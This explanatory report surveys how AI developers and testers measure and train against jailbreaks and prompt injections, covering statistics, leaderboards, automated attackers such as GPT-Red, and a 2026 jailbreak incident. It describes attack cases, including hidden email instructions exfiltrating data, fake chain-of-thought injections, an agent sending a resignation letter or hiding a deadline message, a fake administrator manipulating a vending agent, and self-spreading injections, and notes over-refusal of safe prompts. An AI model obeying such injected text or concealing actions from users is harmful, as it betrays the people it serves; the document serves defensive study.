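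Information about how a defence works also helped attackers. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and treats any action that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without information about this design and 95% of the time with it.

The adaptive tests do not measure how often real attacks on a commercial service would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their search against the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which a hosted service can keep secret. A company may also close an attacker's account before a long search finishes. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

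On a selected group of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's participants together succeeded every time. This suggests that a company relying only on automated attackers would have missed weaknesses that people could find. It does not show that a typical participant was better than the search, because hundreds of people trying different ideas have an advantage over one program.

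### Repeated attempts and small samples

An attacker who fails can usually try again. With a chance *p* of success on each of *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 0.5%, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, 39% within 100 and 92% within 500.

Real results differ from this formula's predictions because attackers learn from refusals or repeat themselves, and because some goals are harder to reach than others. Suppose an attacker can reach one goal in 200 on every attempt and can never reach the other 199. The average success rate per attempt is 0.5%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at every goal reaches only 0.5% of them, instead of the 39% the formula predicts.

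Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how large the error can be when testers extrapolate from a single attempt. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection against the model while it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% on the eighth attempt and neared 100% long before the 200th. Testers who want to know the success rate after 200 attempts therefore have to run all 200.

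A test in which no attack succeeds can be just as misleading. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 independent attempts would still fail in 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of such tests, so a rate of about 1% remains plausible after 300 failures. As a rule of thumb, when none of *n* attempts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. An attacker with a 1% chance on each independent attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so a system that blocked every attempt in the test could still fail against most attackers who tried 100 times.

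Comparing two releases requires even more data. If 12 of 400 attacks succeed against one model and 6 of 400 against its successor, the measured attack success rate has halved, but two equally robust models would show a drop at least this large about 12% of the time. The uncertainty is greater if the 400 attacks were 20 attempts at each of 20 goals, because attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. Adding new goals is then more useful than adding attempts per goal, unless the purpose is to measure how much repeated attempts help an attacker.

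### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that measures robustness by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built their attacks from 67 components, such as role-play, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. Most of the ideas came from published research, code collections and online forums. The researchers wrote their own versions, because developers tend to block the exact wording of prompts that circulate widely.

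The components can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They prepared 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five subjects (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats). To save money, they tried each combination on a small sample first and used the full set only for the most successful. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

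| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit because no attack succeeded, so the true cost could be far higher. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that the amounts assume an attacker who already has its toolkit and are not estimates of what a jailbreak would sell for. For Grok 4.5, an attacker interested only in cyberattacks would need to spend about $24.

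With the expert's choices, the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the expert mostly did best on the same models and subjects as the random search. A team with little money could therefore use random combinations to find where its defences are weak, but not to measure how weak they are.

The two zeros are compatible with the UK institute's record of breaking every system it had tested, because a model can be very well protected against common jailbreaks and still have a weakness that a specialist can find. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which take more resources but can work better against strong defences. They also tested models only in conversation, not as agents. Fable 5 had needed a new classifier in June after a reported bypass, then resisted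 all 1,500 combinations in July.

FAR.AI's results also depend on its automated grader, which uses a small OpenAI model to judge whether each answer complies, whether it is relevant and how many of the expected harmful details it contains. When the researchers compared the grader's decisions with human judgements of 600 attempts, they found that it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed the same share for every jailbreak, one that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but they suggest that the leaderboard undercounts universal jailbreaks.

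The grader was weakest in biology, where it missed 33% of real successes. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in that subject, while the expert's combinations had produced ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The grader should have missed many successes for both versions, so the improvement is probably real, though Grok 4.5 may still have a few universal jailbreaks that the test missed. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

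FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a model must resist these common jailbreaks well enough that no known or easily discovered variant reliably extracts usable help with the weapons or cyberattacks covered. Several developers already use the necessary defences, so a model that fails is behind current practice. Meeting the standard may still leave a model vulnerable to other attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, and plans to update it as attacks and defences change.

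### What breaks a trend line

When a company's reported attack success rate falls from 8% to 4% between reviews, its defences may have improved, or the test may have become easier, perhaps because the attackers changed. The FAR.AI results show that replacing random choices with one person's judgement can raise the success rate more than tenfold on an unchanged model. Measurements of expert hours are also hard to repeat, because the experts gain experience and may leave. When new people join the testing team, they should attack the previous model as well as the new one.

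New attacks can have the same effect. F5 Labs updates its security scores every month. Its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) records that three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models lost between 11 and 18 points from one edition to the next. The largest fell from 92.37 to 77.58. Its weights are public and do not change from month to month, so the most likely explanation is that the test became harder. Someone who saw only the two scores might have thought Alibaba had weakened the model's defences.

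Switching to a new grader can make a defence look better than before, especially when real successes are rare. If a grader wrongly counts 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, a true attack success rate of 0.2% would appear as about 2.4%. Switching to a perfect grader would then cut the reported rate by more than 90%, although the defence had not changed. Having people read every apparent success can remove most of this error when successes are few.

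For larger tests, a panel of models can do some of the checking. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compares Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. The same five models reviewed every apparent success against each model, and a success counted only if at least four reviewers agreed. Using the same panel throughout makes the comparison fairer, though its models may make the same mistakes. Because the panel reviews only apparent successes, it also cannot recover real ones that the first grader marked as failures.

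Some tests become less informative as models get better at them. The Decoder reports that no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of similar scenarios, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%. A later model cannot improve on zero, so Anthropic would need harder scenarios to show further progress. This has already happened with other tests. Anthropic based its claim that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 partly on a new benchmark. Such a claim is sound if the developer runs both models on the new benchmark, but the new scores do not belong on the same trend line as scores from older benchmarks.

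Changing the number of attempts also makes results hard to compare. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that prompt injections still succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts, although the rates developers reported had been falling slightly. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test. Extra attempts help the attacker, so they cannot explain the lower rate, but the difference would be a 25-fold improvement only if the attacks and goals also matched.

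Confusing the success rate per attempt with the success rate per scenario can also distort a comparison. Digital Applied (2026) cites success rates for adaptive attacks in coding tasks of 0.41% on Fable 5 and 2.09% on Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, attackers rarely succeed. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the attempts were independent, attackers would succeed in about 56% of scenarios.

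### Combining a fixed set with a hidden one

A regression set allows a fair comparison over time, but developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. A hidden set shows how well a defence works against attacks its developer has not seen, but testers have to replace those attacks as they become known, and the new attacks may be easier or harder. Testers who use both sets can tell these effects apart. The invented attack success rates below are for a company that kept its spring model available and tested it again in autumn.

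| Test | Spring model | Autumn model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression set | 6% | 1% |
| Hidden set written in spring | 14% | 12% |
| Hidden set written in autumn | 22% | 19% |

Attacks in the regression set became six times less likely to succeed. The improvement on the hidden sets was much smaller, which suggests that the developer has fitted its defence closely to known attacks. If the company had tested each model only on the hidden set from the same season, it would have compared 14% with 19% and wrongly concluded that the new model was weaker. Because it also ran the spring model on the autumn set, it can see that the attacks became harder to defend against.

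After the autumn review, the team can add the spring set's attacks to the regression set and begin writing a new hidden set. It should finish any comparisons before withdrawing the old model. Outside testers usually have to send their prompts to the developer's servers, where the prompts may remain in logs. A set can therefore lose its value after one use unless the developer agrees not to train on it.

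Public leaderboards have adopted parts of this approach. FAR.AI withholds some attacks, and Scale Labs adds private prompts to the public ones in its FORTRESS benchmark, so that models cannot have learned all of them in training. Scale Labs also reports how often each model refuses harmless requests. Without that score, a developer could improve its model's ranking by making it refuse nearly everything.

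### What developers disclose

Developers publish many of their robustness results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gives separate results for different products, numbers of attempts and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. With a graphical interface, they succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, and safeguards reduced this only to 57.1%. Anyone planning to let the model operate a computer could not have seen this risk from a single average.

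Anthropic also reports scores on Gray Swan's outside test. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains for the latest versions. The 0.2-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could come from the safeguards or from chance, so readers should be careful about treating similarly small gaps between other models as progress.

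The cards also record some declines. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved the results, so a business that uses the model without those instructions may get less protection than users of the chat service. A fair comparison between releases should use the same system prompt.

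OpenAI often reports the share of attacks that a model resists, which can make large differences between models look small. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October results for an updated GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. Indirect injections therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time against Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra, so if OpenAI used the same test for both, they succeeded almost 14 times as often against Sol.

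OpenAI repeats its tests when it updates a model. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) came out five weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra and again covers jailbreaks, conversations with several messages and prompt injection. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, includes a change log, which makes corrections to published results easier to notice.

An outside test of the same model shows why each layer of defence needs its own result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions, including one without the classifiers that normally check for biological misuse. An early version without these classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, whereas previous models tested in the same way had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards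 had refused them throughout, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the weakness. The classifiers would then have been the main protection, and the model would probably have answered if they failed.

SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and had a corrected version of the model by 6 November, eleven days before the public release. Testing before release gave OpenAI time to repair the model. After release, OpenAI might have had to rely on the classifiers while it retrained the model.

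FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three competitors' models with the same attacks and grader, so the results can be compared directly. The test does not cover prompt injection, which the Anthropic and OpenAI figures in the next table measure.

| Developer and model | Result | What it measures | Who designed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Success of prompt injections after 15 attempts | Gray Swan |
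| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | Share of indirect prompt injections that succeeded | OpenAI |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | Share of random combinations that were universal jailbreaks | FAR.AI |

The three percentages are close, but they don't show which developer has the best defences. The Google figure is especially alarming because each of those combinations works on most harmful requests in at least one subject, and an attacker needs only one. A 2% success rate for individual prompt injections could be a serious problem for an agent that can send money, but would be a much smaller one for an agent that can only read web pages.

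## Automated attack discovery and retraining, December 2025 to 2026

Adversarial training can make an agent less likely to obey prompt injections, but one trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn to resist only those. Developers therefore repeat the training with new attacks. Writing good attacks by hand is slow, so Google and OpenAI have built automated attackers that can generate thousands of them and adapt them to each new model.

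### Phi-3 and Gemini

Microsoft trained its small Phi-3 models in repeated rounds, which *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls a "break-fix" cycle. In each round, staff trained a model on safety examples, ran standard tests and passed the most promising version to a separate red team. The red team attacked it partly by hand and partly with software that sent prompts and scored the replies. The team's findings guided the next round of training.

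After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Microsoft measured this on prompts from the same red team whose findings guided the training, so the figure is weak evidence of resistance to new kinds of attack. The finished models also refused some legitimate requests. On XSTest, a public set of safe and unsafe prompts, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of unsafe prompts but also 26.4% of safe ones. Microsoft continued the rounds with its next model. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), a two-week exercise found several more risky behaviours, which the company addressed with further training.

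Google relied more heavily on automation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of attack programs that Google runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In the main tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry that contains a hidden instruction to send the attacker private information, such as a passport number, from earlier in the conversation. The attack program cannot see that conversation, so it has to find wording that works across many conversations. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, finding a highly effective injection cost less than $10.

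Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections paired with safe responses. The training included attacks using the email tool but none using the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how well the training carried over. The researchers ran three kinds of attack afresh against the new model. In TAP ("tree of attacks with pruning"), a language model writes many injections and develops the most promising. Actor-critic uses one model to write injections and another to suggest improvements. Beam search adds random pieces of text and keeps those that make success more likely.

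| Attack success rate | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Training almost eliminated the attacks that used random text, but TAP worked nearly as well as before on the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues think that Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably limited the improvement against attacks in ordinary language.

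Google could easily have missed this weakness. Before running the new attacks, the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate dropped from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. That result alone would have suggested that the new model was much more robust.

In the calendar test, a warning after the untrusted text telling the model not to reveal private information helped more than the training did. It cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%. Combining the warning with the training was therefore the best defence, though most of the protection came from the warning. Such a warning can get in the way when a user wants the agent to share personal details, for example to book a flight.

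### The Atlas attacker

OpenAI applied a similar process to Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving a goal. Reinforcement learning suits attacks on agents because an injection may take tens or hundreds of steps to cause harm, and its success may not be clear until the end.

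The attacker writes a draft injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had come across the injection, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the agent noticed the injection, the attacker can see why and rewrite the text. It repeats this several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so outside attackers have less to learn from.

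In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation.

OpenAI uses successful attacks in two ways. First, it retrains the agent, concentrating on attacks that the current version fails to resist. In December 2025, after its automated attacker found a new class of injection, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a newly trained version. Second, it studies records of the attacks for weaknesses outside the model, which can lead to changes in monitoring, the agent's safety instructions, or other safeguards.

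OpenAI also feeds techniques that outsiders use against its products into the same process. Staff look for signs of attacks across its services, reproduce the methods they find and use the results to improve the defences. This helps keep the training relevant, because an attacker model that practises only in simulation could become very good at tricks nobody else uses and miss simpler ones that are already spreading.

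OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. The announcement gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so it is better evidence that the process finds new attacks than that the retrained agent resists them.

### How GPT-Red learns

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a stronger attacker that learns by self-play, training against other models while they train against it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

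Each round begins with an ordinary task for a defender model, such as searching the web or fixing code. The system chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as obtaining private data. GPT-Red tests draft attacks on the defender and submits one final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach.

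GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one by ignoring the injection and completing the user's task, so it cannot do well just by refusing to act. Both models then learn from the result. Once the defender resists one kind of attack, GPT-Red must find another to keep earning rewards. Early in training, it wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it produced "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own.

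OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Training against a varied group of defenders led attackers to search for each model's particular weaknesses. An attacker trained against defenders that did not change became good at beating those models but did worse against others.

A smaller experiment provides the clearest evidence that self-play itself helps. The researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests outside their training.

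GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and had already used weaker versions on earlier models. The company keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders cannot use it. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI predicts that more robust models will help it train better attackers, which will make later models safer. The attack success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, but those models also differed in other ways, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this process.

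According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, searching for universal jailbreaks. It planned to run automated red teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 was in use, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreaks people reported.

### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers by recreating scenarios from a public competition, none of which it had used to train GPT-Red. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

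*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original competition, which Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, an agent checked a user's email for urgent messages. A successful injection made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of the summary.

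GPT-Red led partly because it could test its attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the human attackers when OpenAI asked it to write a single attack without such tests, and much better once it could try out drafts. The competition's participants could also see how an agent responded before they submitted an attack, but they divided their efforts among 13 models whose names were hidden, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one.

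The human figure also averages over people with very different levels of experience. GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than the average contestant, but a company that used it in place of human testers could still miss attacks, as the automated search by Nasr and colleagues did. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

GPT-Red's training improved its attacks on unfamiliar targets. In ten held-out tests, the researchers asked GPT-Red to steal data from a coding agent that used GPT-5.4 mini. With the same tools, GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier tests but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

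### How well GPT-5.6 resists new attacks

A powerful attacker helps defence only if models trained on its attacks also learn to resist other attacks. GPT-5.6's results vary widely depending on how closely the test resembles its training.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts, for GPT-5.6 Sol | Same attacker, held-out scenarios |
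| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | 3.77% of attempts, for GPT-5.6 Sol | Same attacker, scenarios similar to the competition's |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | From 11% to just under half | Deliberately kept out of training |
| Human attacks from the competition | None | Written by outsiders, but for older models |

The 0.05% figure is GPT-Red's successes divided by all the queries it sent to GPT-5.6 Sol, including early drafts. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The 84% result against GPT-5.1 counts scenarios instead of attempts, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

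Indirect injections succeeded about 75 times as often per attempt as direct ones, although the tasks were different. They are the greater danger for an agent, because a stranger can place them in a web page or an email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives lower rates for the two cheaper models, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Lower rates don't necessarily mean better judgement, since *Gemini 2.5* (2025) attributes some of a small Gemini model's low rates to its limited ability. Luna was also the least robust of the three GPT-5.6 models on another of OpenAI's injection tests.

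OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed the company's hardest direct-injection test a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. This is a large improvement on a test that OpenAI designed, but the ratio does not show how many attacks still work, since a fall from 30% to 5% and one from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold. The results for fake chain-of-thought attacks are more informative: GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Those attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had trained to specialise in them, so the improvement shows that the company can repair a serious weakness once it has found it.

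The held-out tests are better evidence of whether the training carries over. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset out of training for each general kind of task, such as web search, and left out agentic coding altogether. GPT-5.6 improved on all of these tests, but the share of attacks it resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

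These rates are higher than a typical attacker could expect, because OpenAI selected some of the attacks for their strength and tested the model without its other safeguards. Grading errors also made a perfect score impossible on some tests. Even so, the 0.05% figure is not a reliable estimate of how GPT-5.6 would cope with unfamiliar attacks.

The perfect score against human attacks is also limited evidence of robustness, because the competition's participants wrote those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Replaying old attacks can be misleading. Google's Gemini 2.5, for example, resisted most old injections but then failed against new ones.

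OpenAI ran all of these GPT-5.6 tests itself. TechRepublic points out that independent testing is still needed to determine how well the results apply elsewhere. An outside attacker with different ideas would test the model better than one who reused GPT-Red's methods.

Outside participants in the competition found weaknesses in Gemini 2.5 Pro even though Google had used its automated attacks to train the Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. The ranking is not exact because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. Gemini might also have done even worse without the training.

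The benefits of training against prompt injections may not extend to jailbreaks. Without its other safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as recent earlier models, according to its system card. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, images and attacks that develop over several messages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that human testers will continue to cover the gaps in images and longer conversations.

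### Later models and other developers

Indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, down from 3.77%. The earlier rate exactly matches GPT-5.6 Sol's, which suggests that OpenAI used the same test. But the updated GPT-6 Sol did much worse than Astra, so customers cannot assume that every new model from a company is as robust as its flagship.

Anthropic has also used automated attackers. Dziemian and colleagues mention that developers have evaluated leading models, including Anthropic's, with Shade, an attacker that Gray Swan trained. In Gray Swan's outside test, attacks succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, which shows progress between models but doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

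Gray Swan intends to repeat its competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. This would regularly give developers new attacks from people who had no part in training the models. Participating companies receive the attacks on their own models and can use them in training, which is another reason to write new scenarios each time.

Developers will also have to train against new kinds of attack. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red discovered injections that could spread like a computer worm. In simulations, agents copied the malicious instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents might read them. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations. It plans to train future models to resist such attacks. Outside commentators also want companies to restrict which agents can write files or send messages.

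### Training or tighter permissions

Those commentators argue more broadly that limiting what an agent can do is more dependable than teaching it to recognise every trick. When Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, listed new training methods and overlapping safeguards among its protections. The blogger mbgsec objected in a reply, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), that "There is a lot we can do today with engineering, not more training."

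Much of this engineering starts from what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is especially vulnerable if it can read untrusted content, see private data and communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then put an instruction in the content to have the agent send the data out. If the agent lacks any one of these abilities, the theft fails even when the model follows the attacker's instruction. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses Meta's proposed "Agents Rule of Two", which builds partly on this idea.

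GPT-Red's attack on a vending machine agent shows how a limit can help. The agent, Vendy, was made by Andon Labs and sets prices and takes orders for a machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. In response, Vendy cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, ordered an item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

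Training might teach Vendy to distrust similar messages. A program that checked administrators' identities separately would reject such messages however convincing they were. The system already had a minimum price of $0.50, and a minimum based on each item's cost would have prevented both discounts. Neither the identity check nor the cost-based minimum requires anyone to predict the attacker's wording.

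Limits can also make an agent less useful. A conference talk summarised by the website Conffab gives the example of a treasury agent that processes invoices and sends payments. The agent could not do its job without both reading documents from strangers and communicating with the outside world. TechRepublic recommends giving agents only the access their tasks require, checking every action against the user's authority, and asking a person to approve payments, data exports and destructive operations.

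Some attacks use only the permissions an agent needs for its job. An email assistant must be able to mark messages as read, and the contract-deadline attack required nothing more. An injection can also bias a shopping agent's recommendation without extra permissions. Human approval does not always help, because the agent may describe a harmful action as routine or leave it out of its reply. Dziemian and colleagues note that full records of an agent's actions are usually too long and complex for people to check effectively. For these attacks, developers still need a model that recognises manipulation.

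OpenAI answers its critics by saying that it uses both approaches. Its Atlas announcement advises people to keep the agent logged out of accounts that a task does not need, and to give it specific instructions instead of letting it handle their email however it thinks best. The agent should also ask for confirmation before important actions such as purchases. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Shi and colleagues at Google likewise conclude that training alone is not enough.

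The remaining disagreement is largely about how much protection should depend on the model and how much work companies should leave to users. Advice to stay logged out protects only the users who follow it. A developer could instead start each task with no access to the user's accounts and add permissions as the task requires them, though this would interrupt the user more often.

In an invented example, 100 malicious invoices reach a payment agent, and each has a 3.77% chance of success. On average, about four would succeed. If the agent needed approval for any payment above $500, the expected loss would be at most about $1,900, provided that each successful invoice led to only one unapproved payment. Retraining that lowered the success rate to 0.21% would reduce the average to about one success in every five such batches, but a single success could still empty the account if there were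 no payment limit.

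## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026 and the ranking of fixes by severity

Companies usually know of more weaknesses than they can fix at once, so they need to judge which are most serious. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed sharply about how serious one jailbreak was, and two of Anthropic's models went offline as a result. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale, partly to give developers and governments a common way to describe such findings.

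### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

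After learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on Friday 12 June, citing national security. Anthropic had to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the government was concerned that a jailbroken model could give the wrong people the means to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic complied but disagreed. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the company called the finding only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

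Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It reports that it found the same flaws using many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers blocked as a precaution.

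These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence of what else the technique could do. If Amazon happened to choose easy flaws, the same prompts might have led Fable 5 to harder ones that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest model, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. A more convincing test would apply the technique to flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

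Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that is too vague to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could already find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so blocking Amazon's examples probably made little difference to security. The classifier would be more useful against attempts to extend the technique to harder flaws.

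Researchers from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't support this. FAR.AI's leaderboard test in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This evidence is more independent, but the test did not use attacks that adapt to the defence. Resilient Cyber also mentions a claimed jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, who used lookalike characters and fictional stories. On 30 June, Anthropic said it considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor.

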